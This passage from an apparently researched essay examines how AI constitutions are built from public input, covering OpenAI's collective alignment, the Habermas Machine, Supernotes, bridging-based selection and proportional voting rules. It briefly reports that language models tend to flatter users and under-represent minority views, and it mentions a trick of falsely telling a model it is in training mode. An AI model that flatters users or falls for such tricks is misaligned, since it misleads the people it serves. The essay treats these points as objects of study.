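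Internal reviewers adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI was less willing to change rules that rank higher in the Spec, especially those it sets for the whole platform. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

The exercise did not require changes to have support across groups, so a change could raise average agreement by pleasing the American third of the sample while reducing agreement among participants from a smaller country. OpenAI acknowledged that disagreements among participants reveal cultural divides, and left these divides to future research. An advantage of the survey over a vote on short statements is that people judged actual responses rather than words like "respectful". But they judged each case separately, so someone who favoured a permissive answer may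 not have considered what would happen if millions of people received it.

CIP, Anthropic's partner in the 2023 experiment, has continued to collect public views through Global Dialogues, its series of international surveys about AI.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system for writing statements of agreement is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* explains how it chooses a statement for a small group:

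1. Each member writes an opinion on the question.
2. A language model trained for the task writes 16 possible group statements based on those opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the 16, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
4. The system repeats this until it has four winners.
5. The members rank those four themselves, and the same voting rule picks the final statement.

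The members therefore see only four of the 64 candidates, and the rest are eliminated using predictions. Tessler and colleagues tested the system in a citizens' assembly and found that the groups using it moved towards a common position.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs, and a statement that would beat every other one head-to-head wins. In a group of ten, a statement that six people rank first therefore wins even if the other four rank it last, so the rule cannot ensure that opposing sides both accept the result. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the wording of winning statements, but only on average across groups, which does not protect the minority in any particular group.

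The Schulze method's result also doesn't depend on how many copies of a statement the model produces, provided every voter treats them as identical. Suppose the model writes 99 neutral summaries that voters consider interchangeable and one that insults a minority. The insulting summary wins if a slight majority prefers it.

### A rule that gives minorities a veto

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* proposes replacing the Schulze method with a rule based on the proportional veto core, which gives every group of voters a veto in proportion to its size. In the paper's simplest procedure, a model writes a pool of statements, and randomly chosen voters, one at a time, each remove the statement they like least until one remains. The number of statements needed for a reliable result depends on the accuracy required, not on the size of the population.

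The researchers tested the idea on simulated people. For each of six political topics, GPT-5 mini played 100 voters with different backgrounds, writing a statement for each and ranking all 100 statements from each voter's point of view. The researchers gave the voting methods only 20 voters and 20 statements, then scored their choices against the full 100. A score of 0 means that no group has grounds for a veto, and higher scores are worse. On abortion, a veto-based rule scored 0.0008 on average, the Schulze method 0.0108 and a vote for each person's favourite statement 0.0865.

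They also asked a GPT model to write a new statement instead of choosing an existing one. The model did fairly well on abortion when the voters were politically mixed, but much worse when they were all conservative:

| Source of the statement on abortion | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto-based rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| GPT, given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| GPT, given 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
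| GPT, given 20 statements and the voters' rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| GPT, given descriptions of the voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Statement chosen at random | 0.0700 | 0.1360 |

With conservative voters, three of the four GPT methods did worse than picking a statement at random. The model's statements seem to reflect its default picture of the public rather than the voters it was given, even when it had their rankings. The gaps were largest on abortion. But with mixed voters, the model given 20 statements also did worse than a random choice on policing, the environment and trust in institutions, the three topics the researchers classed as least polarised.

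That classification is doubtful because the researchers measured polarisation by how far the average rating of statements on a topic lay from the middle of the scale. If half the voters gave every statement 0 and half gave it 10, the average would be in the middle, and the topic would count as not polarised at all.

A larger limitation is that language models rather than people ranked all the statements, and their rankings may be more consistent than people's or reflect shared preferences that people don't have. The researchers found the same order among the voting rules in data from real elections and surveys, which is some reassurance about the rules but not about the generated text. How much the veto helps a minority also depends on which model writes the pool of statements. If the model seldom writes anything the minority would like, the minority can only remove the worst of the statements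 it dislikes.

### Supernotes

De, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, used generated text to combine proposed Community Notes into a single note that a wider range of raters might accept. On 91% of posts with a proposed note, no note had won enough support across viewpoints to appear. Some of the notes that fell short were one-sided, and others left out relevant information.

For each post, GPT-4o mini writes 100 candidate notes based on the notes people have already proposed. A second model, trained on 2.1 million real ratings, predicts how a random jury of Community Notes contributors would rate each candidate. It draws each juror's rating at random from the predicted probabilities, because always choosing the likeliest rating would make a jury whose members each had a 60% chance of finding a note helpful appear unanimous. The Community Notes algorithm turns the predicted ratings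 into a score. The system removes candidates that are biased, speculative or too long, or that add new links, and picks the highest scorer from the rest.

De and colleagues asked 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, to compare Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts, without knowing which was which. The participants preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. In a second test, 20 people compared Supernotes with randomly chosen candidates from the same model and preferred the Supernotes 61.5% of the time. The second test is more relevant here because the same model wrote both texts, so the difference comes from the jury and the filters. It suggests that choosing text for its predicted support across viewpoints improves it, though by less than the first result implies.

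The choice of posts favoured Supernotes, because De and colleagues included only those for which their system predicted that the Supernote would beat the existing notes and score above 0.4, the level a note needs to appear. When people rated the Supernotes, the average score was 0.32, which was better than the 0.24 for existing notes but still too low to appear. Picking the best of 100 predictions tends to select those that are too high. The small number of ratings, about five for each note, may also explain part of the shortfall, since the algorithm pulls scores based on little evidence towards zero.

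### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

The most deeply opposed communities in any of these projects were Israelis and Palestinians. Konya and colleagues worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. More than 100 peacebuilders took part, including Jewish and Palestinian citizens of Israel and Palestinians from Gaza and the West Bank. The organisers used Remesh dialogues, bridging-based ranking and language models over several rounds to produce joint statements, including demands to world leaders. At least 84% of participants on each side agreed with the final statements.

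Real people voted on the final wording, and the software did not create the groups they belonged to. But people who work for peace are much more likely than their neighbours to want a joint statement. The result shows that the method can help willing people from two hostile communities agree on a text. It is weak evidence about whether the wider communities would accept that text, and an AI constitution would have to apply to people who never chose to take part.

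### Agreement through vagueness or persuasion

A system that selects text for its predicted approval may learn to write text that is hard to object to, and the easiest way to do that is to be vague. "Treat every user fairly" would probably please both sides of most disputes about fairness, because each side could read its own view into it.

The Remesh results somewhat support this worry. In the medical guidelines, 80% of voters supported a clause on general advice about healthy living, but only 64% supported one that ranked medical sources by trustworthiness. *Chain of Alignment* compares the 96% support for its goals with 76% for an earlier guideline on mental health. The 76% matches the figure for a 2023 clause telling the AI to respond kindly in a crisis and suggest a helpline. Konya and colleagues suspect that support rose because people no longer had to predict which behaviour would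 work. That may be part of the reason, but goals such as compassion are also less specific than instructions, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

Supernotes provide evidence that text written to win agreement across opposing groups need not be vague. Participants rated them better than existing notes at covering a post's claims, providing context and citing good sources, none of which a vague note would do well. But a note has to address a particular post, which limits how vague it can be, and a general principle doesn't have that limit.

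In 2023, Konya and colleagues suggested a direct test in which several people are given the same policy and a set of cases, to see whether they apply the policy in the same way. If people from opposing groups endorse a statement but draw opposite conclusions from it, they agree only on its wording.

Persuasion is harder to detect. When views within the Habermas Machine's groups moved closer together, members may have understood each other better, or some may have given up a view they had good reason to hold because they read a fluent statement. In the 2023 Remesh dialogues, support for the guidelines rose each time after people had considered the clauses one by one. Konya and colleagues took this as basic evidence of deliberation, but there was no comparison group, so the rise could also reflect growing familiarity with the text.

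Enríquez and colleagues also warn that language models tend to flatter their users and that their summaries often under-represent minority views. Hafid and colleagues share the concern about minority views, and limit their study to selecting opinions that people wrote. Enríquez and colleagues still want AI to support public deliberation, but only by helping people to express and compare their views, not by reaching conclusions for them. Drafting a joint statement comes close to reaching a conclusion for participants. A system can avoid this more easily if participants can see the original opinions, change the draft and reject every version.

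The most common safeguard is a final vote by the people concerned, which the Habermas Machine, *Chain of Alignment* and the peacebuilding project all had. A vote lets participants reject a statement they dislike, but it can't stop them from approving one because it is vague or persuasive, so it needs to be combined with a test on specific cases.

### What AI companies use today

Votes across opposing groups have had little documented influence on the principles behind the main chatbots. The clearest example of such influence is still the one principle, on disability, that Anthropic adopted from its 2023 experiment. The company wrote its January 2026 constitution itself.

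OpenAI has gone further in collecting public input but still makes the decisions itself. In February 2025, it reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and said it wanted much broader input. The larger account it published that August describes internal review of proposals, with no requirement that different groups support them. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from 2026, again lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms OpenAI is investing in.

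The October 2026 revision appears to continue this arrangement. OpenAI calls the Spec a description of how it wants its models to behave, and Newsroom America reports that the revision added a default of following relevant social norms. Where groups have different norms, the company or the model has to decide which are relevant. Both companies therefore probably chose the principles they were using in late 2026 themselves, with public input in OpenAI's case, rather than selecting them by a rule based on agreement across groups.

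There is a reasonable argument for some company review of the public's proposals. OpenAI's reviewers considered whether a permissive rule could allow manipulation on a mass scale, and whether a model could reliably infer what a user intended. Participants ranking four responses had no way to judge either. But this doesn't justify ignoring which groups object to the company's own proposals. OpenAI could keep the final decision and still report the level of agreement with each section of the Spec in the country or political group that agreed with it least.

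## Testing whether the selected principles give guidance

If a cross-group filter rewards vague wording, it could produce a list that nobody objects to but nobody can use. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that ambiguity also helps lawmakers pass bills. The paper cites two of the 75 principles from Anthropic's 2023 experiment as too vague to follow, one favouring the "most worthwhile" response and the other the "most acceptable". Most of the other principles are more useful, but they often conflict with one another.

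### What the 75 principles ask for

The principle that favours the response with "the most good qualities" gives just as little guidance. Such principles still affect training, because the grader draws one principle at random for each comparison and would draw one of these three 4% of the time. In those comparisons, the grader's choice reflects whatever it already treats as a good response.

Popular principles can still give guidance. Hardly anyone would object to protecting privacy or to making clear that a response comes from an AI, but both principles can change what a model does. A model that followed them would refuse to find a stranger's home address, and would admit to being a machine even to a lonely user who hoped it was a person. Another principle favours responses that resist tricks, such as a false claim that the model is in training mode.

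The list also contains principles that few people would have predicted. One favours the response most accessible to people with disabilities, another the "least scary" response, and a third the response that shows the least jealousy towards humans. The filter therefore let through more than platitudes.

Repetition seems to be a bigger problem than empty principles. The researchers merged duplicates, but at least eight principles in Anthropic's published list still require truth, honesty or accuracy in slightly different words.

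### What the trained model's answers suggest

The Public model refused to tell a scary story about death, but the Standard model told one. This is the clearest sign that a single principle changed the Public model's behaviour. In another example that Huang and colleagues published, a user said the weather was "squirbly". The Public model asked what the word meant, as one of its principles recommends, while the Standard model only apologised for not knowing.

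The moon-landing answers are harder to trace to a principle. Both constitutions discourage conspiracy theories, but only the Public model defended the landings. The public's many principles about facts may explain the difference. Or the Standard model may have refused to take a view because its constitution, unlike the public's, favours responses that don't imply the AI has opinions.

The Public model was less direct when asked whether climate change is real. It declined to judge, then reported that the scientific consensus overwhelmingly indicates climate change is real. The public's list includes principles favouring both facts and information that reflects all sides, but none for deciding which questions have only one side.

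### Tests an organiser can run

A good test for vagueness is to ask whether a reasonable person would ever accept less of the quality a principle favors in exchange for something else. A privacy principle passes because some people would give up a little privacy to find a missing relative. A principle that favors the more acceptable response fails, because anything a person gained from the other response would make that response more acceptable. A quicker test is to ask whether anyone would endorse the opposite principle. Horror fans would choose the scarier story, so a principle against scary stories passes, while a principle favoring the response with the most good qualities fails because nobody wants the fewest. But this test is too harsh, and can wrongly reject the privacy principle because few people would endorse the most invasive response.

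Organisers can also measure how often a principle favours one response over another. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* with the 21 seed statements from Anthropic's experiment. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, thousands of pairs of responses and asked which one better followed each statement, with the option of choosing neither. They showed each pair in both orders and dropped the cases in which the order affected the answer. A principle that almost never favours one response is either too vague or irrelevant to the prompts. If it is irrelevant, the prompts may concern topics that no principle on the list covers.

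Even if a grader can often use a principle to choose a response, the principle may give no guidance, because the grader may just choose the response it would have preferred anyway. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Llama-3-8B, apply 185 principles to conversations in which people had already chosen the response they preferred. One principle simply favoured "the better answer". In the conversations about helpfulness, the model using this principle matched the human choice 68.5% of the time, compared with an average of 58.6% for all the principles.

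An instruction to pick "the better answer" is a useful control. If a grader told to pick the "most worthwhile" response makes the same choice in 98 pairs out of 100, the phrase "most worthwhile" adds almost no guidance.

The most important test for cross-group selection is whether people from different groups pick the same response. Suppose 90% of each group choose the same response in every pair, but the two groups favour opposite responses in half the pairs. Two members of the same group will agree 82% of the time, and two members of different groups only 50% of the time, no better than chance. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Buyl and colleagues made this comparison.

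### How well judges agree

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models acting as judges, as in Constitutional AI. In a study by He and colleagues, five open models judged whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with rules based on 56 of Anthropic's principles. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to reach a unanimous verdict in more than half the conversations. Unanimity is a demanding standard, because if each judge independently departed from the usual verdict just 13% of the time, the five would still fail to be unanimous in about half the conversations. But for two of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than 85% of conversations, which would require each judge to depart from the usual verdict about a third of the time.

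One of those two rules required responses to clearly recognise a right to equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination. Both opinion groups endorsed a very similar principle on the public's list. Some of the disagreement probably arose because the rule was irrelevant to the conversation. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, it is unclear whether an ordinary answer recognises anyone's rights. The rest of the disagreement may reflect different ideas of what equality requires, which would be more worrying.

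He and colleagues also tried telling the judges how to read the rules, using 12 approaches adapted from law, such as reading a rule narrowly for its wording or broadly for its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no such instruction. Organisers could publish a reading guide with a constitution. But reading a principle narrowly or broadly can change what it requires, so the voters ought to approve the guide too.

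Even when principles are detailed, models can disagree about whether a response complies with them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models the full text of OpenAI's long Model Spec and asked whether each of 5,000 responses complied. Any two of the models agreed on between 68% and 77% of the responses. The researchers had written the prompts to force a choice between two values, so agreement would probably be higher in everyday use.

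In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. One judge accepted the response because nothing in it was false, while another rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. Two voters who both endorsed the public's principle about being "most grounded in facts" could easily disagree in the same way.

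*Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that feedback is relatively predictable when a single model does all the grading. That would make training more consistent, but by choosing the grader, the developer would settle disputes that the voters never considered.

There is less evidence about people. Buyl and colleagues looked at pairs of responses where all the seed statements that favoured either response favoured the same one. Human raters had chosen the other response in 28.9% of these pairs in one dataset and 14.4% in another. The raters had judged the responses for other projects and were not working from the seed statements. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that such choices come from misreading or ignoring the text of the principles, but they are better evidence that the statements leave out some of what people look for in a response, or that GPT-4o misapplied the statements.

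### Which principles steer a model

Kyrychenko and colleagues also tested which principles a model follows after training. They trained a small model on Anthropic's 58 principles, then had Llama-3-8B compare its responses with those of the original model, one principle at a time. If training had no effect, the trained model would win about half the comparisons. It won 63% on avoiding aggression and 62% on not giving an impression of medical authority, but only 26% on friendliness and 25% on putting humanity first. The average across all 58 principles was 45.5%, so by this measure training on the list made the model slightly worse at following it. The prompts may be partly responsible, because they came from a harmlessness dataset, and a model that learns to be cautious with such requests can seem less friendly.

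The researchers conclude that models follow specific, negatively worded principles more easily than abstract, positive ones. Before training, positive wording had looked better because it raised the odds that the model's choice matched a person's by 27%, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 56%.

The evidence that specific principles work better seems stronger than the evidence that negatively worded ones do. Kyrychenko and colleagues classed the principle with the lowest win rate, on ethical awareness, as negatively worded. The Public model's answers also suggest that specificity matters. The "least scary" principle is worded negatively and the one about asking for clarification is worded positively, but both describe behaviour that anyone could recognise in a response, and both seem to have had an effect. This is encouraging for the public's list, which mostly uses positive wording.

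Another of their results suggests that repetition among principles has little effect. They used a statistical method to choose 15 of the 58 principles, dropping those that overlapped with others or fitted no stable theme. A model trained on these 15 did about as well as one trained on all 58 in tests of safety, general knowledge and mathematics, and it was better at resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards.

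### Contradictions that a high threshold rules out

Even clear principles give no guidance if they contradict each other. Consider three statements:

- The AI should treat politics and religion alike.
- The AI should give its opinions on politics.
- The AI should never give its opinions on religion.

Any two of these statements are compatible, but nobody can consistently hold all three. If a different third of the voters rejects each one, every statement has 67% support, and a majority vote would adopt a contradiction.

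A high enough threshold prevents jointly inconsistent statements from all being selected. If k statements are jointly inconsistent, each consistent voter approves at most k − 1 of them. Their average support is then at most (k − 1)/k, so they cannot all exceed that level. The limit is 50% for a contradictory pair, 67% for three statements and 83% for six.

Anthropic's experiment had a GAC cut-off of 0.723. To reach that product, the two groups' agreement rates must average at least √0.723, or 85%. The limits for inconsistent sets apply within each group, so they also apply to the plain average of the two rates, whatever the groups' sizes. Since 85% is above the 83% limit for six statements but below the 86% limit for seven, the cut-off rules out inconsistent sets of up to six.

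Two of the seed statements contradicted each other. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues report that both failed for lack of consensus across the groups. If no voter agreed with both statements, at most one could have received more than 50% agreement.

The guarantee assumes that everyone is consistent and votes on everything. Participants in Anthropic's experiment each voted on about 38 of the 275 statements. If the software had chosen those statements at random, only about 19 people would have voted on both statements in any pair. With so many votes missing, the limit holds only roughly, and only if the people who voted on each statement were a fair sample of their group.

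### Principles that clash in use

A high agreement threshold does not screen out principles that conflict only in certain conversations. One public principle favours the response most likely to go along with a user's questions "without filter", and another favours the "least harmful" response. People can consistently endorse both, because the same response satisfies both for most requests. But if someone asks how to pick a lock, or how much of a medicine would be dangerous, the two principles may favour different responses.

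Such clashes are fairly common. In Buyl and colleagues' tests, at least two seed statements favoured different responses in 15–20% of pairs. The contradictory seeds raise that figure, but the public's list is more than three times as long, which gives its principles more chances to conflict.

Because nobody ranked the principles, the random draw strongly influences which side wins. At least 15 of the 75 principles discourage harm, abuse or hatred, while only a few favour openness or helpfulness. Suppose that for a risky question 15 principles favour a cautious response, three favour a full answer and the rest favour neither. The cautious response would then win 15 of every 18 comparisons in which the principle made a difference. That ratio depends on how many differently worded versions of each idea were left after merging, not on a choice the voters made.

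The choice of grader also matters. Buyl and colleagues inferred how different graders rank the seed statements from the responses they chose when statements conflicted. In one dataset, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered about 36% of pairs of statements differently from the human raters. DeepSeek-V3 ordered 53% differently, about as many as a random ordering would.

### Principles as limits

A defender of general principles could reply that their purpose is to set limits, so they don't need to show which of two good responses is better. A model that never bullies users, never shows them how to hurt themselves and never passes itself off as human is better than one that does any of these things, even if its principles give no other guidance.

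In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a user asked how to build tools for self-defence in a dangerous situation. Every OpenAI model tested refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. All the responses were judged to comply with the Model Spec. Its limit kept out the dangerous answers but gave no reason to prefer the more helpful refusals.

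This is a good answer to the charge that widely shared principles are useless, but a less convincing defence of the public's constitution, because the wording used in training turned most of the constitution's limits into matters of degree. Only two of the 75 principles forbid a kind of response outright, one on instructions for self-harm and the other on advice on how to break the law. Nearly all the others require as much or as little of some quality as possible.

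He and colleagues add that broad standards can work well in law because they adapt to cases nobody foresaw. But precedents, appeals and rules about which law prevails constrain how judges apply those standards. Constitutional AI has no comparable constraints, so the grader has far more freedom than a judge.

Organisers could reduce that freedom by asking people to vote on cases as well as principles. Huang and colleagues suggest having participants judge particular responses, and collecting principles at several levels of detail. For example, people who endorsed both openness and avoiding harm could vote on ten requests where the two conflict. If both groups wanted the model to answer the question about medicine, the organisers could add that decision to the constitution as an example. If the groups disagreed, the organisers would know that the shared principles had not settled the question.

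## What happens to values held by a minority

Bridging criteria select a statement only if it has support in every group. This gives a minority some power to block principles it rejects, but almost no power to add principles it values. Its power to block depends on whether the organisers or the software treat it as a group.

### When ten people can block a statement

Suppose 100 people vote on a statement, and 90 agree while ten disagree. The statement's group-aware consensus (GAC) depends on where Polis puts the ten:

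| Position of the ten dissenters | Estimated agreement in each group | GAC |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a group of 60, beside a group of 40 | 0.82 and 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Inside a group of 40, beside a group of 60 | 0.74 and 0.98 | 0.73 |
| In their own group, beside groups of 50 and 40 | 0.08, 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.08 |

With Anthropic's cut-off of 0.723, the statement passes if the ten belong to either of the larger groups but fails badly if they have their own group, even though no votes change. The minimum-approval rule is just as sensitive to the grouping, since the lowest approval rate falls from 83% to zero when the ten move from the group of 60 into their own.

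A group of ten would have more power than it needs. If eight of its members came to support the statement, the GAC would still be only 0.72, so two people could block a statement that 98 support. In the group of 60, blocking it would take 16 dissenters.

In Anthropic's experiment, Polis divided participants into groups of 708 and 386. If everyone had voted on a statement, blocking it would have taken 195 opponents in the larger group or 107 in the smaller, assuming everyone else agreed. A religious community that makes up 2% of the population would have had about 20 members in the sample, too few to block a statement on their own.

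Polis is unlikely to put a minority community in its own group if its members differ from their neighbours on only three of 275 statements, because they will appear close to those neighbours on its two-dimensional map. Organisers could ask about religion or disability and group participants by their answers, but they would then be choosing which minorities get a veto, and an approval rate based on 20 people is very uncertain.

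### A fair share of the list

Having its own group does little to help a minority get a statement selected. Suppose the ten all want an AI to avoid scheduling work on their day of rest. Of the other 90 people, 20 agree and 70 pass because the matter doesn't affect them. Even with the ten in their own group, the statement's GAC is about 0.05, because Polis counts a pass against a statement. A minority's concern can succeed when the majority shares it, as with the public's principle on accessibility for disabled people, but a value that others only tolerate will usually fail.

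Voting theorists have studied a similar problem in committee elections, where a simple count can give the majority every seat. Their most basic remedy is justified representation (JR). When organisers choose k statements for n people, any group of n/k people who all approve the same statement is large enough to deserve one of the k places. JR requires at least one member of every such group to approve at least one selected statement.

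Revel and colleagues give the example of a website with six users, three red and three blue, and room to highlight three comments. A bridging rule picks the three comments with support on both sides, but the same two people, one red and one blue, provide all of that support. The other two reds share a comment they approve, and the other two blues share a different one, but neither comment is picked and neither pair approves any of the three that are. Since n/k is 2, each pair deserves a place. A selection that satisfies JR includes a comment for each pair and still has room for one with cross-group support.

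Researchers tested justified representation (JR) on Remesh discussions of campus protests, using ten questions with 105 to 310 participants each. For each question, they made three selections of eight comments. The first ranked comments by total approval, the second by approval in whichever group (left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning) approved the comment least, and the third by a text classifier's scores for qualities such as respect and nuance. They then repeated each selection with JR required. A participant counted as unrepresented if they approved none of the eight comments.

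| Selection method | Unrepresented without JR | Unrepresented with JR | Questions that satisfied JR without the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total approval | 18% | 5% | 3 of 10 |
| Lowest approval across political groups | 15% | 4% | 5 of 10 |
| Text classifier | 5% | 2% | 10 of 10 |

The bridging rule represented only slightly more people than total approval did. On a question about what makes a protest appropriate, it left out 28% of participants, and JR reduced this to 9%. The classifier did well even though it ignored the votes. Revel and colleagues suggest that the qualities the classifier rewards may appeal to more kinds of people than agreement between three political groups does. They also note that Remesh predicts most of the votes, and its predictions may favour longer comments, which the classifier also favours.

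Requiring justified representation (JR) reduced the selected comments' bridging score, which measures cross-group support, by only about 6% on average. Revel and colleagues also prove that the loss must be small if people fall into a few groups and each group has a comment that all its members approve. With two such groups and 75 places, JR needs at most two of the places, so the total score would fall by less than 3%.

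Hafid and colleagues compared more methods on the same data and varied the number of opinions selected. On the two questions they classed as controversial, choosing by popularity represented people no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. Bridging consistently did better than popularity, but when few opinions were selected it usually left more people unrepresented than JR and related proportional rules did. When more opinions were selected, the proportional rules lost some of their advantage, and a method that only looked for dissimilar opinions sometimes beat them.

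Their results also held in data from a virtual citizens' assembly in the UK, but bridging was not tested there because the public data did not include participants' politics. The evidence that bridging does worse than proportional rules therefore comes from a few questions about American protests. It also applies mainly to lists of one to five opinions, whereas a constitution with 75 principles gives almost everyone something to approve.

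### Why proportional rules may not help distinctive values

A single statement that everyone approves can satisfy JR. If all six users of the website approve "Comments should be respectful" and it is on the list, every possible group has a member who approves something on the list, and the organisers can fill the other two places however they like. In the Remesh experiments, one or two comments were enough to satisfy JR on every question. Hafid and colleagues point out that this left about three-quarters of the list with no guarantee of representation.

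The public constitution from Anthropic's experiment almost certainly satisfies JR already. With 1,002 voters and 75 places, a group needs 14 members to deserve a place. The highest-scoring statement had a GAC of 0.96, so about 2% of voters, or some 20 people, did not agree with it. JR would fail only if at least 14 of those people supported the same statement and approved none of the 75 principles, which is hard to imagine. But JR can be satisfied even if all of them cared most about a statement that did not make the list.

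Balanced justified representation limits how many people each statement can represent. Hafid and colleagues show why this is needed with an example of three voters and a list of three statements. Two of the voters approve statements A and B, and the third approves C and D. A list of A, C and D satisfies ordinary justified representation, although two-thirds of the voters get only one-third of the list. Under the balanced version, each statement in this example can represent only one person, so the organisers would choose A, B and either C or D.

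On the six-user website, each comment could represent only two people. The comment about respect would cover two users, and the other four would need to approve something else on the list. One platitude therefore couldn't satisfy everybody, but three could, with two people assigned to each. A constitution of 75 widely popular principles would probably pass too, because organisers could assign each voter to a principle that voter approves.

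Approval votes don't show what people care about most. Someone who approves both "The AI should be respectful" and "The AI should respect my day of rest" counts as represented if either is selected. Rankings would help. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) traces a requirement called proportionality for solid coalitions to the philosopher Michael Dummett. Under this requirement, with n people and k places, a group can claim a place if more than n/(k + 1) of its members rank the same statement first. With 100 people and ten places, the threshold is about 9.1 people, so the ten could secure their day of rest by all ranking it first, however many popular statements they also approved. Nobody would have to rank 275 statements, since organisers could ask each person for only a first choice.

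### Including a value that others must live with

Guaranteeing a minority a place is easier to defend in a parliament than in an AI model's constitution. If a minority elects one member out of ten, the other nine can outvote that member, whereas a principle in the constitution applies to everyone who uses the model. Aziz and colleagues contrast a buffet, where guests can ignore the dishes they dislike, with ten binding guidelines for supervising PhD students. For the guidelines, they think it may matter more to avoid including too many that any one group strongly objects to than to give every group some it likes. They add that if the participants are polarised, proportional inclusion could produce a joint statement that contradicts itself.

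Organisers can reduce this danger by treating opposition differently from indifference. Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes*, give an example with 100 voters and ten places:

| Proposals | The 60 | The 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten in set 1 | Neutral | Approve |
| Seven in set 2 | Approve | Disapprove |
| Ten in set 3 | Approve | Neutral |

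Counting approvals could select all seven proposals in set 2 and three from set 3, giving the smaller group seven proposals it opposes and none it wants. Subtracting disapprovals from approvals would select all of set 3, which nobody opposes but which still gives the smaller group nothing it wants. Polis's score treats a pass like a disagreement, so it would give sets 2 and 3 the same score, about 0.02. All 27 proposals would fall far below Anthropic's cut-off, leaving an empty list that avoids every objection, as Kraiczy and colleagues observe, but doesn't represent anyone's views.

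Their solution gives each voter an equal budget, in this case 0.1 of a place. A proposal with no opponents costs its supporters one place in total, and opposition raises the price to

price = supporters / (supporters − opponents)

The larger group does better to fill its six places from set 3, because each proposal from set 2 would use up 60/(60 − 40) = 3 of them. The smaller group fills its four places from set 1. Kraiczy and colleagues prove that this method always meets separate guarantees for inclusion and blocking. In this example, the blocking guarantee allows at most two proposals from set 2.

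The method can include a value that others don't mind, but small minorities can easily lose the guarantee because each opponent cancels one supporter. With 100 voters and ten places, a group needs ten more supporters than opponents. A single objection among the other 90 people would remove the guarantee for the ten people who want a day of rest. With 20 places, they would keep it despite as many as five objections.

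Rewording a principle can sometimes avoid the conflict. "The AI should never suggest recipes with pork" would restrict everybody, whereas "The AI should follow a user's religious dietary rules when asked" would affect only users who ask. The second version could plausibly win enough support in every group to meet an ordinary bridging criterion. This doesn't work for values about how an AI should treat other people. A pacifist who wants an AI to refuse all weapons research would gain little from a version that applied only to pacifists.

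### Veto power in proportion to size

To block a statement, a minority doesn't need organisers to recognise it as a group. Research on voting by veto began with Dennis Mueller in 1978, according to *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020), and Hervé Moulin extended it from individuals to coalitions in 1981. Moulin's proportional veto core is the set of options that no coalition can block. A coalition with 30% of the voters can block an option if all its members prefer more than 70% of the options to it. Moulin proved that there is always at least one option that no coalition can block.

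This protects any set of voters who share a strong enough dislike, including people whom clustering would split up among larger groups. It also gives each voter an equal share of the veto, whereas under GAC a member of a small recognised group has far more blocking power than a member of a large one.

Moulin's rule selects a single option. Aziz and colleagues extend it to lists of a fixed length by giving each voter a share of the decision about which statements to leave out. If 100 people ranked 275 statements to fill 75 places, ten who shared the same 20 lowest-ranked statements could keep all 20 off the list. Organisers could respect every group's share by reversing everyone's rankings and using the single transferable vote, a long-established proportional voting system, to choose the 200 statements to leave out. When there are many voters and statements, checking whether a list respects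 every group's share may take impractically long, but any one group can quickly check whether the list respects its own.

Rankings alone can give a strange result, however, because they don't show whether a person finds an option acceptable. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the veto core selects an option that nobody approves, even though each of the other options is approved by all voters but one. With ten people and 11 statements, this happens if each person ranks a different popular statement last, just below the statement nobody approves. Each person can then block one popular statement, which leaves only the unpopular one.

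Dong and colleagues therefore ask people both to rank the options and to say which ones they accept. They call the result collective consent. Organisers judge each option separately and accept as many or as few as pass, so a popular statement doesn't lose its place to another one. In the version they favour, a group can block an option if none of its members accepts it and

s / a > 1 − b

where s is the size of the group, a is the number of people who accept the option, and b is the share of all options that every member of the group prefers to it.

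If 90 people accept a statement and ten reject it, s/a is 10/90, or 0.11. The ten can block the statement if they all prefer more than 89% of the options to it. If only 50 people accept it, s/a rises to 0.20, and the ten can block it if they all prefer more than 80% of the options to it. The same minority has more power over a statement with weaker support. A group with nearly half the voters can block almost anything it rejects, and no option passes unless at least half the voters accept it.

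Several rules were tested on five collections of data. The most relevant to AI contains 319 cases in which people ranked four AI responses to an ethical prompt and could mark any of them as unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, majority approval accepted at least one response that a proportional veto would have blocked. With four responses, this means roughly that more than a quarter of the people ranked the response last and found it unacceptable. A purely proportional veto had the opposite fault in 52 cases, accepting a response that fewer than half the people found acceptable. The favoured rule avoids both faults by definition, so the experiment is more useful for showing that such conflicts occur in practice. Their frequency varied widely. They occurred in none of nine political surveys but in 37 of 60 cases about whom to prioritise for a kidney.

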